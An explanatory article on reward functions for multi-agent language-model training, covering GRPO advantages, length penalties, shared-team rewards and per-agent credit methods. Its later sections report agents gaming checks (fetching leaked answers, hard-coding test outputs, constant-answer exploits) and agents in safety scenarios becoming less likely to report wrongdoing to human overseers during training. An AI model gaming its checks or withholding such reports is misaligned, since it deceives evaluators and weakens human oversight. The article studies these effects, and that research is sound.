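# Reward functions for multi-agent language model training: accuracy, length and tool-call penalties, learned reward models and prompted judges

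## How a finished multi-agent run becomes a training signal

A reward function assigns a number to the result of an attempt at a task. Reinforcement learning uses that number to train a model, making behaviour that led to high scores more likely and behaviour that led to low scores less likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after a model has learned to predict text, mostly on mathematics, programming and web research. On longer tasks, the model works as an agent. It writes a request to a tool such as a search engine, software carries out the request, and the model reads the result before it continues.

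Several agents can also split a task between them, and researchers have only recently begun to train such agents together. Zhang (2026) surveyed work up to May 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, and nearly all of the work collected there appeared within an eighteen-month span. Rewarding a team is harder than rewarding one agent because a team produces dozens of separate texts, many of them written at the same time by agents that cannot read each other's work, but usually only one result at the end. Training has to adjust how the agents write all of those texts based on the score of that result.

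### The rollout and its end

*WIDESEEK-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a team with a common structure to fill in tables, such as one listing every national park in New Zealand with its founding year, area, island and regional council. The orchestrator, which the paper calls the lead agent, has a single tool that starts subagents, and it can hand out up to ten subtasks per turn. The subagents search and open pages in parallel, each seeing only its own subtask and results. Once all have finished, the orchestrator reads their final messages, without the reasoning that led to them, and either delegates again or writes the table. The orchestrator has at most ten turns, and each subagent has at most twenty. One small model, Qwen3-4B, plays every role under different instructions.

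A rollout includes every message, tool call and result from every agent in a run. After training, an average WideSeek-R1 rollout had about four orchestrator turns and fourteen subagents with six turns each, about 91 turns in all, with 84 searches and 74 page visits. Zhang proposes recording such a run as a graph. Its nodes are events (a decision to delegate, the start of a subagent, a message, a tool call, a returned result, a merging of results), and its arrows show which events depended on which. A plain list of turns, which would be enough for one agent, is not enough for a team whose orchestrator decides during the run how many agents there will be.

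In principle, any event in the graph could receive a score. The simplest choice is to score only the terminal state, where the rollout stops. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines an outcome reward this way, as zero at every step before the last and the score of the complete response at the last.

Some rollouts reach a limit before they give an answer. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a setup with at most 64 decisions per attempt, where the reward is 1 only at the turn that gives an answer, and only if that answer is correct. A run that uses all 64 decisions without answering therefore scores 0, the same as a run with a wrong answer, even if one more search would have found the right one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checks,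 cites a finding that penalising cut-off responses adds noise to the reward, and another that leaving such responses out of training helps when the token budget is short but not when it is long.

Those results come from single models. In a team, one subagent can hit its limit while the rollout as a whole succeeds. If the final answer has a valid format, WideSeek-R1 excludes from training the work of any agent that overran its limits, so that a failed subagent is not rewarded for a success it did not contribute to.

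### From a score to a change in the weights

A score of 0.7 is not good or bad in itself. On a hard task it may be the best the team has ever done. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the default in most multi-agent work, gets its standard of comparison by having the model attempt the same task several times. For a group of *G* rollouts with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the group-relative advantage of rollout *i* is

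$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $s$ its standard deviation. Some versions leave out the division by $s$. Training then raises the probability of the tokens (the word fragments a model writes) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push, up to a cap on how far one update may move the model.

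WideSeek-R1 gives every token of every agent in a rollout the same advantage. This keeps training simple but leaves the problem of credit assignment unsolved, because a subagent that found the facts gets the same advantage as one that strayed from the task. Agents can still differ in weight, because Xu and colleagues average first over each agent's tokens and then over the agents. A rollout with thirty subagents therefore counts no more than one with three. They adopted this to stop the orchestrator from starting more and more subagents without improving the answer.

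*Mosaic*, by a different group (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), describes a baseline that averages over all the tokens of a rollout at once. This choice affects how much weight each agent gets. If an orchestrator writes 1,000 tokens and its only subagent writes 9,000, the orchestrator carries half of the rollout's weight under the first scheme and a tenth under the second.

One effect of subtracting the mean, whatever the kind of reward, is that a constant added to every score in a group cancels out. If every score rises by 0.1, the mean also rises by 0.1, so no advantage changes. A bonus for using a search tool therefore matters only while some rollouts in the group fail to earn it.

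The same arithmetic makes training fairly tolerant of random scoring mistakes. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones at random, a wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and a right one 0.8. The 0.1 common to both cancels, leaving a gap of 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. In general, as Gupta and Joshi set out, the gap is one minus the sum of the two error rates. As long as it stays above zero, random mistakes slow learning but don't change its direction. This tolerance doesn't extend to errors that depend on how an answer looks, because those errors don't cancel. If a certain opening phrase makes the checker accept wrong answers, rollouts with the phrase outscore rollouts without it, and the model learns to use the phrase.

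The other consequence is that a group with equal scores teaches nothing. Every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the compute spent on the group changes no weight. When answers are simply right or wrong and the model succeeds with probability *p*, this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight attempts, the chance that all succeed or all fail is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time, 43% for one it solves 90% of the time, and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured how many problems are wasted this way in a standard pool of 37,970 mathematics problems. An untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model was right on all eight attempts or wrong on all eight for 51.4% of them.

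The usual remedy is to discard tied groups and generate more. To reach the same accuracy, this took about twice as many rollouts as Koyluoglu's method, which predicts beforehand which problems will produce different scores within a group. That comparison comes from training a single model, and ties waste more compute in a team because each attempt is much larger. Generating rollouts took nearly 90% of the time in each WideSeek-R1 training step, and the run used about 3,000 GPU-hours even though the model is small by current standards.

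Scores with partial credit make exact ties rarer, but near-ties remain, and dividing by *s* enlarges their small differences. Suppose a judge scores four answers 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, and the differences come only from the judge's inconsistency. After division, their advantages are identical to those of four answers scored 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that without the division, the size of the update scales with the spread of the scores, so small differences produce small updates. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains a single research agent with a judge whose repeated scores vary slightly, subtracts a mean and does not divide, for this reason.

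Division can also cancel a setting that the designer believes to be in control. *APR* (2026) works through a group from a single model in which every answer is correct and the reward is $1 - \beta L$, with *L* a measure of redundant length and *β* the strength of the penalty. Subtracting the mean removes the 1. Dividing by the spread, which is itself proportional to *β*, removes *β*:

$$A_i = \frac{-\beta\,(L_i - \bar L)}{\beta\, s_L} = -\frac{L_i - \bar L}{s_L}$$

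A tiny length penalty now affects the update as much as a large one, and the model learns only about length from the group. The algebra is the same for a team, except that someone has to decide which agents' tokens to count in *L*.

Some designers want this tie-breaking. In Mosaic, Xu and colleagues rank rollouts by the number of sessions they used, where a session is a stretch of work in one context, such as a subagent's. When every rollout in a group succeeds, those with fewer sessions get a positive advantage and those with more get a negative one. The designer sets the strength of this effect separately.

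### Four sources of a score

All of the above holds wherever the numbers come from. In practice they come from four places.

A check against truth compares the result with something known to be right, such as a reference answer, a set of unit tests or a formal proof checker. It takes little compute and is hard to game, but someone has to supply the reference answers or tests. For WideSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Pro answered each question twice, and Xu and colleagues discarded any question on which fewer than 90% of the table cells agreed. This gave them 20,000 tasks at about ten cents per question. Comparing the two answers cannot catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

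Different checks also make different kinds of error. Figures collected by Gupta and Joshi show that at least 99% of the answers rule-based mathematics checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7 to 14% of correct answers, and 42 to 65% on general science questions. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong code. An automated attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. Pan and colleagues rate the risk of gaming rule-based rewards as low, which looks too optimistic for code. Even a perfect check measures only the result, not the resources used to reach it, whether the reasoning was sound, or which agent deserves the credit.

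A penalty for resource use can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, by counting tokens written, tools called or seconds elapsed. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) applies one to individual decisions of an orchestrator. It adds up the resources used by everything that follows from a decision and compares the total with the average for the alternative decisions tried at the same point. The reward is positive if the total is below that average and negative if it is above. Because this penalty doesn't measure whether the work was worth doing, and doing nothing often uses the fewest resources, it makes sense only alongside some measure of quality.

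Where no reference answer exists, a learned reward model can predict one of those measures. Developers collect labels or pairwise comparisons of outputs, from people or stronger models, and train a model to reproduce them, typically as a single score. This allows training on open-ended work, but it requires a large labelled dataset, and the score comes without an explanation and doesn't reflect qualities that the labels didn't capture. As the agents improve, their outputs become unlike those in the dataset, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Pan and colleagues point out that even small rewordings can shift its scores considerably.

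A prompted judge is a general language model with instructions, often a rubric, for scoring outputs. It needs no training data, only a capable model and well-written criteria, and it can read a whole report or transcript. It is also the easiest of the four to fool. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on one set of mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker made no false acceptances and 10.4% false rejections, while a language model in the same role made 33.6% and 16.2%. Some judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. A judge assesses what its rubric names and what it can verify from the text it is given, so it may not detect that a cited page doesn't contain the claim.

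The boundaries between reward types are loose. The judge in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* receives the reference answer and returns only yes or no, so it works as an accuracy check that allows different wordings.

Zhang instead sorts rewards into eight families, mostly by what they score. Each row below gives where the reward usually comes from and the main way Zhang expects it to go wrong.

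| Family | Where the number comes from | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared team outcome | Checker or reference answer | Free-riding: agents that add little earn full credit |
| Individual agent | Each agent's own result | Agents favour subtasks they can already solve |
| Role-specific | A rubric for each role | Rubrics of different roles do not fit together |
| Process | Trained model or rule that scores steps | Padding with extra steps |
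| Tool use | Outcome of each tool call | Needless calls, faked successes |
| Debate or verifier | Judge model or outcome of a debate | Judge and agents drift together; too many messages |
| Orchestration | System measurements such as speed-up | Subagents that do no useful work |
| Hybrid | Weighted sum of the others | One term drowns out the rest |

The same type of reward on this list can come from different sources among the four. A process reward, for example, can come from a learned model, a judge or a simple rule. Hybrids are the most common type among the larger systems, and in every hybrid Zhang found, people had set the weights by hand rather than having them adjust automatically during training. WideSeek-R1's reward formula is a hybrid of shared outcome, tool use and a length penalty. The survey classifies it under orchestration, but the formula has no term for delegating well or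 finishing sooner.

### WideSeek-R1's reward, worked through

The formula is short enough to follow by hand. If the format is valid, the reward of a rollout is

$$R = r_{\text{ans}} + r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{tool}} - r_{\text{len}}$$

and if the format is invalid, the reward is 0.

The main term, $r_{\text{ans}}$, is item F1, which compares the team's table with the reference table cell by cell. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of delivered cells that are right) and recall (the share of reference cells that the team delivered), so a low value of either makes F1 low. The New Zealand table has 65 cells, with thirteen parks and five columns. A team that returns ten parks without a mistake has a precision of 1, a recall of 50/65 and an F1 of 0.87.

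The two bonuses are flat amounts, one for a valid table and one for using a search or browsing tool at least once. The length penalty is zero up to a threshold of *T* tokens, grows in a straight line from there to a limit *M*, and then stays at its maximum *α*:

$$r_{\text{len}} = \alpha \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{L - T}{M - T}\right) \quad \text{for } L > T$$

The published settings are 0.1 for format, 0.05 for tool use, 0.1 for *α*, 3,000 tokens for *T* and 5,000 for *M*. *L* is defined as the length of the response, so it is unclear whether the subagents' tokens count.

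This example uses invented settings, chosen to make the effect of the penalty easy to see. Both bonuses are 0.1, *α* is 0.5, the threshold is 4,000 tokens and the limit is 8,000 tokens. Four rollouts attempt the same task.

| Rollout | Item F1 | Tokens | Bonuses | Penalty | Reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 4,000 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.425 |
| B | 0.9 | 8,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.025 |
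| C | 0.5 | 3,000 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | +0.125 |
| D | invalid format | – | – | – | 0 | −0.575 |

The mean is 0.575. B has the most accurate table of the four, but training reinforces it only a fifth as strongly as C, which got barely half of its table right but kept it short. Dividing by the standard deviation (0.363) changes the scale but not the ratio.

B has a small positive advantage only because D's formatting failure lowered the group's mean reward. If D had formatted its answer properly and otherwise matched C, it would have earned 0.7, the mean would have risen to 0.75, and B's advantage would have been −0.15. Training would then make B's answer, the best in the group, less likely, along with all the subagent searches that contributed to it.

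*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in training a single model. In its example, three of six answers are correct, and a length penalty cuts their rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantage of the longest correct answer falls from 1 to −0.17, so training discourages it even though it is right. DRPO instead compares correct answers only with one another, so length can reduce how strongly training encourages a correct answer but can't make training discourage it. This works when answers are either right or wrong. Item F1 doesn't divide answers that way, so a designer would first have to decide which tables count as correct.

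Much of the trouble comes from the settings. In the invented example, any *α* above 0.1 puts A ahead of B, and any *α* above 0.4 also puts C ahead of B. With WideSeek-R1's published settings, the same four rollouts would receive rewards of 0.90, 0.95, 0.65 and 0, and B would come first. The whole penalty is at most 0.1 under those settings, so length can never outweigh an accuracy gain of more than 0.1.

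The zero for invalid format is the harsher term. Rollout D would score zero even if its table were nearly perfect except for one broken row. Under the published settings, a well-formed table with every cell wrong earns 0.15 if the team searched at least once, so a confident wrong table scores higher than an admission of failure in any other format. Xu and colleagues limit the effect of the zero by training on only some turns of a rollout like D. They always include the orchestrator's final turn, where the formatting went wrong, and otherwise include only turns that got stuck in loops or exceeded the limits, so subagents that did their part aren't penalized.

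Training with this reward raised the team's item F1 from 31.2% to 40.0% on WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 table-filling tasks. The experiments vary the training data and which agents use the trained model, but they do not remove the reward terms one at a time, so the contribution of the bonuses and the penalty is unknown.

Adding the terms up before comparing rollouts also loses information. B's 0.6 and C's 0.7 are close, although one is an excellent answer with large penalties and the other a poor answer with small ones. *GDPO* (2026) gives an example with two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Totals of 0 and 1 produce the same pair of advantages as totals of 0 and 2, so a rollout that satisfies both criteria gets no more credit than a rollout that satisfies one. *GDPO* therefore normalises each reward separately before adding them.

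*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), which also studies single models, keeps the sum and limits the penalty. Its authors note that no penalty can protect every good answer, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. When fifteen of sixteen answers are correct, some of the longer ones may have to fall below zero. They require only that a hypothetical answer with the group's top task score and average length have an advantage of zero or more. The invented group passes that test even with D repaired. An answer with B's accuracy and the average length of 4,500 tokens would earn 1.04, well above the mean of 0.75. B, at 8,000 tokens, would still have a negative advantage.

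## One shared outcome reward for the whole team: Avalon-M1

WideSeek-R1 gives every agent in a rollout the same advantage, but each subagent does one piece of research and stops, and the result is always a table. In November 2026, the company General Reasoning tried the same idea on longer and more varied work in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026). The company trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents on 147 kinds of task, in attempts that could last five hours. Its method, reinforcement learning from collective rewards, does not estimate what each agent contributed.

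### The team and its reward

The orchestrator, which the paper calls the CEO, reads the task and plans a team. It can hire up to eight subagents, give each a role such as data engineer, and choose their tools. Subagents stay until the end unless the orchestrator fires them. They share files, post on a message board, send each other direct messages and can read any teammate's full record. All the agents run on the same weights, so a subagent specialises only through its instructions and what it has read so far.

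A rollout ends when the orchestrator gives its final message, when the task itself ends, or when time runs out. Rewards arrive with particular tool calls, so different agents can earn different amounts along the way. The reward of rollout *i* is the sum of them all:

$$R_i = S_{i,1} + S_{i,2} + \dots + S_{i,n}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $S_{i,k}$ is everything that agent *k* earned during the rollout. The model attempts each task sixteen times, and the totals become group-relative advantages. Every token that any agent wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. Training skips the text that an agent only received, such as tool results and teammates' messages.

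Avalon-M1 adds three penalties to the task's own rewards. Two of them apply to faulty tool calls. A turn with a malformed call loses 0.1 per token, and a step whose call raises an error loses 0.05 per token. If these penalties counted toward the team's total, one malformed 200-token turn would lower it by 20 points, on tasks where success often earns 1. The training software can attach a reward to the turn that earned it, so the two penalties probably apply only to the agent that made the mistake, although the formula doesn't exclude them from the team's total.

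The third penalty is for hiring too few agents. Each group of rollouts gets a hiring budget, and each rollout is penalized in proportion to the number of places it leaves empty. The penalty is scaled to the size of the rewards in that environment. Once all sixteen rollouts fill every place, it no longer affects their advantages. The penalty depends only on the number of hires, so a rollout can avoid it by hiring subagents that do nothing.

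Zarov and colleagues exclude an agent's tokens from training when it gets stuck repeating itself. In several environments where scores can be negative, they also exclude rollouts that scored exactly zero. Otherwise, in a betting task where most attempts lose money, refusing to bet would beat the group's average and the model would learn not to bet.

Tasks such as trading, where the aim is to grow a sum of money, get a different advantage formula. With $R_i$ now standing for the logarithm of a rollout's growth in wealth, and *K* for the size of the group,

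$$A_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}} - 1\right]$$

At *β* = 1, only average wealth matters, so one very large win can make up for several bankruptcies. As *β* approaches zero, the advantage for a single bankruptcy falls toward negative infinity. The chosen value, 0.2582, is cautious but limits the worst advantage to −3.87 before a final rescaling, the same minimum as GRPO with sixteen rollouts.

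### Why a deadline rewards parallel work

The reward described so far does not depend on speed. One agent working for six hours gets the same reward as eight agents working for one hour if they reach the same result. Teams also scored about as well as a single agent that wrote the same number of tokens, so without a reward for speed the model would have little reason to learn to delegate and send messages.

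Zarov and colleagues therefore stop each rollout at a time limit and count only what the team has earned by then. The limit rose steadily over training, from two hours to just over five. Time is measured as derived latency, so delays from a busy computing cluster don't count against the team.

For example, suppose a task has 100 tests to pass. One agent passes 20 an hour, while a team spends half an hour hiring and planning, then passes 40 an hour.

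| Time limit | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 20 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 60 |
| 6 hours | 100 | 100 |

With a two-hour limit, the team earns a higher reward than the single agent because it works in parallel. With six hours, both pass everything and earn the same reward, even though the team finishes after three hours and the single agent after five. Saving time therefore raises the reward only when the agents can use that time to earn more. In a typical training step, 35–50% of rollouts ran until the limit, and the rest earned nothing extra for stopping early.

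In training, every rollout in a group has the same hiring budget, so a lone agent never competes directly with a team of eight. The deadline favours teams that divide the work well over teams with the same size limit that spend their hours on planning and messages.

A deadline works badly when the only reward comes at the end, so most of the training tasks were ones where unfinished work could still be scored, such as by the share of tests passed, the value of a portfolio or the points in a game. Starting with a short time limit gives feedback sooner, and raising it later gives teams a chance to make up the time they spent planning. Nobody measured whether this schedule made training more efficient. The model's reasoning also became terser, which Zarov and colleagues suspect is a response to time pressure.

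### What the trained teams could do

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. That average covers four hiring budgets, including a budget of zero, so part of the gain comes from a better single agent. The next table compares different ways of running the finished model to isolate the effect of the team. The fifth column of scores is for a single agent that had to write as many tokens as the team of eight hires before it could submit. In the last column, eight agents worked without communicating and another copy of the model picked one of their answers.

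| Benchmark (score in %) | One agent | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 | Up to 8 | One agent, more thinking | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (hard searches) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
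| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard subset (coding) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding programs) | 30.6 | 31.8 | 31.1 | 31.2 | – | – |

With up to eight hires, the team beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 points on average across all 16. On most coding tests, the team did no better than the single agent. The SWE-Bench subset has only 51 tasks, so the drop from 27.5% to 23.5% is a difference of two tasks, and the gain with two hires is a difference of four. On a betting benchmark, the single agent lost about 4% of its money and the team lost 23%, despite the cautious advantage formula.

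Letting one agent think longer produced about four fifths of the team's gain on the benchmarks where the team scored higher. Eight agents working separately averaged within a point of the team, so most of the improvement came from using more tokens. The team's clear advantage was speed. It reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent needed for its extra thinking, and in just over half the time the separate agents needed. This fits the reward, which favored getting more done before a deadline and had no term for using tokens efficiently.

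Training taught the model to use a team. Two other models scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks when they moved from one agent to eight hires in the same setup, though Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the setup may just have been unfamiliar to those models. During Avalon's training, the share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In software projects, lead engineers went from about 1% of hires to 11%. The reward has no term for reviewing or leading, so it could only reinforce these habits through their effect on the team's result.

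The experiments do not compare shared-reward training with another training method. Zarov and colleagues had no compute left to train only single agents on the same tasks, and they did not train a version with individual credit. A shared reward was enough to produce useful teams, but another reward might have produced better ones.

### Free-riding and blurred credit

The usual objection to a shared reward is free-riding. Zhang's survey of orchestration traces lists it as an open limitation of an early method that extended GRPO to cooperating agents. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents that rely on their teammates as a persistent problem, both with language models and in earlier multi-agent research.

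A second complaint is that one score gives too little information about a long rollout. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts typical agent runs at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. When such a run fails, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct calls after it. Only four of the survey's 56 core methods are for multiple agents.

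Both complaints are right about any single rollout, but the average over many rollouts can still favour the more useful behaviour. Suppose a subagent searches in half of its rollouts and idles in the other half, and the team succeeds 60% of the time when it searches and 50% when it idles. Idling still gets a positive advantage half the time. But relative to the overall success rate of 55%, the average advantage is +0.05 for searching and −0.05 for idling, so training favours searching.

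A single outcome of 0 or 1 varies by about 0.5 around its average, ten times the effect to be learned, so it takes roughly 400 rollouts before the gap between the two habits is twice its standard error. If the team succeeds equally often either way, both averages are zero, and nothing in the reward discourages idling.

Avalon gives two indirect measures of free-riding, neither of which counts the agents who did nothing useful. The share of teams in which a subagent planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%, which looks unlike free-riding. But the amount of code written grew only as the number of subagents to the power 0.41, so eight subagents wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. This is partly because many tasks had a fixed target that needed only so much code, and because coordination took 30% of working time with a budget of eight hires, compared with 12% with one.

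### Giving each agent its own credit

An alternative is to ask what would have happened without the agent. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, define the contribution of agent *i* as

$$\Delta_i = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\neg i}$$

where $R_{\text{joint}}$ is the team's reward and $R_{\neg i}$ the reward with agent *i* removed. They test this method, CCPO, on pairs of agents that solve mathematics problems. A Thinker writes some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and answers. To score the Thinker, they also have the Solver answer alone. With correct answers worth 1 and wrong ones 0, the Thinker's credit is as follows.

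| Solver with the Thinker | Solver alone | Shared reward | Thinker's CCPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 | +1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The second row describes a free-rider, which gets zero reward under CCPO. CCPO can't compare the team's results with and without the Solver, because the team has no answer without it, so the Solver's reward combines the team's result with its own.

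CCPO beat a shared reward on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, for all four models trained with GRPO, but by only 1.0 to 2.2 points. On the much smaller AMC23, three models scored 10 to 15 points higher with CCPO and the fourth scored 12.5 points lower. With another training algorithm, one model scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with a shared reward. Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra compute for the Solver's solo attempts. This is therefore weak evidence that CCPO improves accuracy, and it covers two agents taking one turn each.

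Removing one agent at a time still takes far less computation than the fullest version of the idea, the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. For nine agents, that means valuing 512 possible subteams. *COSAC* (2026) estimates individual credit for four small models that answer science questions in turn. Its experiments used ten questions. When the reward required the agents to agree on the correct answer, the method learned faster than GRPO with a shared reward and ended at 0.91, compared with 0.84 for GRPO. At another setting of the reward, GRPO with a shared reward finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error.

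Li and colleagues also prove that subtracting the counterfactual leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the counterfactual doesn't depend on what the agent wrote in this rollout. It works like the group mean in GRPO, which an agent can't alter by writing something different. CCPO's raw counterfactual credit therefore discourages free-riding no more than a shared reward does, though it may make the updates less noisy.

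Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, work this out for teams in general and then for a common special case, in which several agents each propose an answer, a router picks one, and only that answer is graded. In their example, the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's 20%. The table shows agent 1's average rewards, and agent 1's contribution is the change from a team in which agent 2 always answers.

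| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Shared reward | Paid only when picked | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

Rewarding only the agent that the router picks trains agents to get picked, whether or not that helps the team. When both answers are right, agent 1 adds nothing but still receives 0.8 for taking agent 2's place. When agent 1 is wrong and agent 2 is right, agent 1 harms the team but receives no penalty. In both rows, agent 1's reward exceeds its contribution by 0.8, which is what agent 2 would have received from the picks that went to agent 1. This bias disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers.

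A shared reward has no such bias. On average it moves each agent in the direction that most improves the team, but each update also includes noise from the random choices of the other agents and the router. A contribution signal removes some of this noise but adds some of its own, because it relies on an estimate of what the team would have earned without the agent. Ben-Gal and Tong measured this on school mathematics problems with three agents. An exact contribution, which requires grading every answer, had 0.26 times the noise of a shared reward early in training and 0.48 times after training. An estimate from only the graded answers had 1.9 times the noise early on and 15.4 times after training. This estimate divides by the router's probability of picking each agent, which is tiny for some agents when the router is confident. A modified signal without that division was less noisy than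 the shared reward, but three-agent teams trained with it learned no better.

Larger teams gave a clearer result. Ben-Gal and Tong built 21 teams of nine agents. Three agents in each team stayed untrained, and the other six formed two sets of three identical copies. Within each set, one copy learned from the shared reward, one from a reward given only when it was picked, and one from its estimated contribution. Because the copies were on the same team, any luck that affected the team affected all of them. The router picked agents at random, which removed the bias of rewarding only the picked agent and kept the noise in the contribution estimate low. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the number of copies that ended more than five points below where they began.

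| Learning rate | Shared reward | Paid when picked | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

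The planned test covered the three lowest learning rates. At those rates, the contribution copy beat the shared-reward copy in 24 of 30 comparisons. It beat the copy rewarded when picked in 21 of 30, which was not a clear win. The contribution copy's best learning rate was twice that of the shared-reward copy.

This is good evidence that a shared reward becomes a greater disadvantage as a team grows, but it doesn't apply directly to Avalon. These nine agents never exchanged messages, and each trained agent had its own adjustable weights. The test also left out GRPO's division by the spread. In the three-agent measurements, that division made the modified signal nearly twice as noisy as the shared reward.

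Avalon deals with the noise mainly by averaging over more rollouts. Early updates used 3,200 rollouts, in 200 groups of sixteen, and later ones used up to 14,400. Zarov and colleagues say the method needed these large batches, and doubt whether it would work unaided for hundreds of agents. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 avoids the problem by freezing its subagents and training only the orchestrator. Keeping the reward simple also has a precedent in cooperative StarCraft tasks, where agents trained on the team's reward alone did as well as agents trained with methods built to assign individual credit.

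### How agents gamed the checks

Most of these arguments assume that the team's score is correct. Checking answers against the truth is hard to game only if the environment doesn't reveal the answer elsewhere, and Avalon's environments often revealed it. Zarov and colleagues audited the environments before training and every one to three days during it, and made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments.

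The most widespread fault was leaked answers. In 60 environments, feedback or error messages contained part of the reference answer or details of the hidden tests. In others, agents could recover the official solution from a project's version history. When engineers closed one route, agents often found another. After engineers cleaned up the history in one coding environment, agents fetched the project or its fix from the internet in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

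Some agents passed the tests without doing what the task asked. When told to build a program from scratch, they wrapped an existing one. One agent was asked to write a compiler but instead stored the expected outputs of the known test programs and looked them up. It scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. The environment already changed names and spacing in the test programs to catch such lookups, but the agent's lookup ignored both.

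Other checks gave too much credit for a constant answer. In a task to build an interpreter, a program that reported an error for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended on exactly that number. The remedy is to subtract what an uninformed answer would earn. For a task that sorts valid inputs from invalid ones, for example, the reward can be

$$J = \text{share of valid inputs accepted} - \text{share of invalid inputs accepted}$$

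A program that accepts everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, one that rejects everything scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that decides by coin flip averages 0.

Single agents also find such shortcuts, but with a shared reward the whole team learns from them. If one agent finds a leaked answer, the team's total reward rises, and training reinforces every message in the rollout, including those from teammates who did honest work or did not notice.

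### Refusing harm and reporting it

The reward measures only the task, so Zarov and colleagues tested what else changed during training. They used three scenarios and ten versions of the model saved between steps 50 and 200, with 30 runs for each version. In the first scenario, agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, engineers were under pressure to sign a doctored safety report. The third reconstructed a July 2026 incident in which isolated AI agents coordinated over an improvised message board and none alerted a human. In the reconstruction, planted agents urged the others to join a cyberattack.

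No agent took control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of engineers refused to sign at every stage. Reporting to humans changed much more than refusal did.

| Scenario | Measure of reporting | Step 50 | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Runs with a report to the inspector | 100% | At most 7% from step 100 |
| Doctored report | Engineers who refused and also told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
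| Cyberattack | Runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 20% at step 100, 0% from step 186 |

The agents mostly still recognised the problem, but more and more often they considered reporting it and then didn't. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97% or more of runs up to step 180, though in only 70% at step 200.

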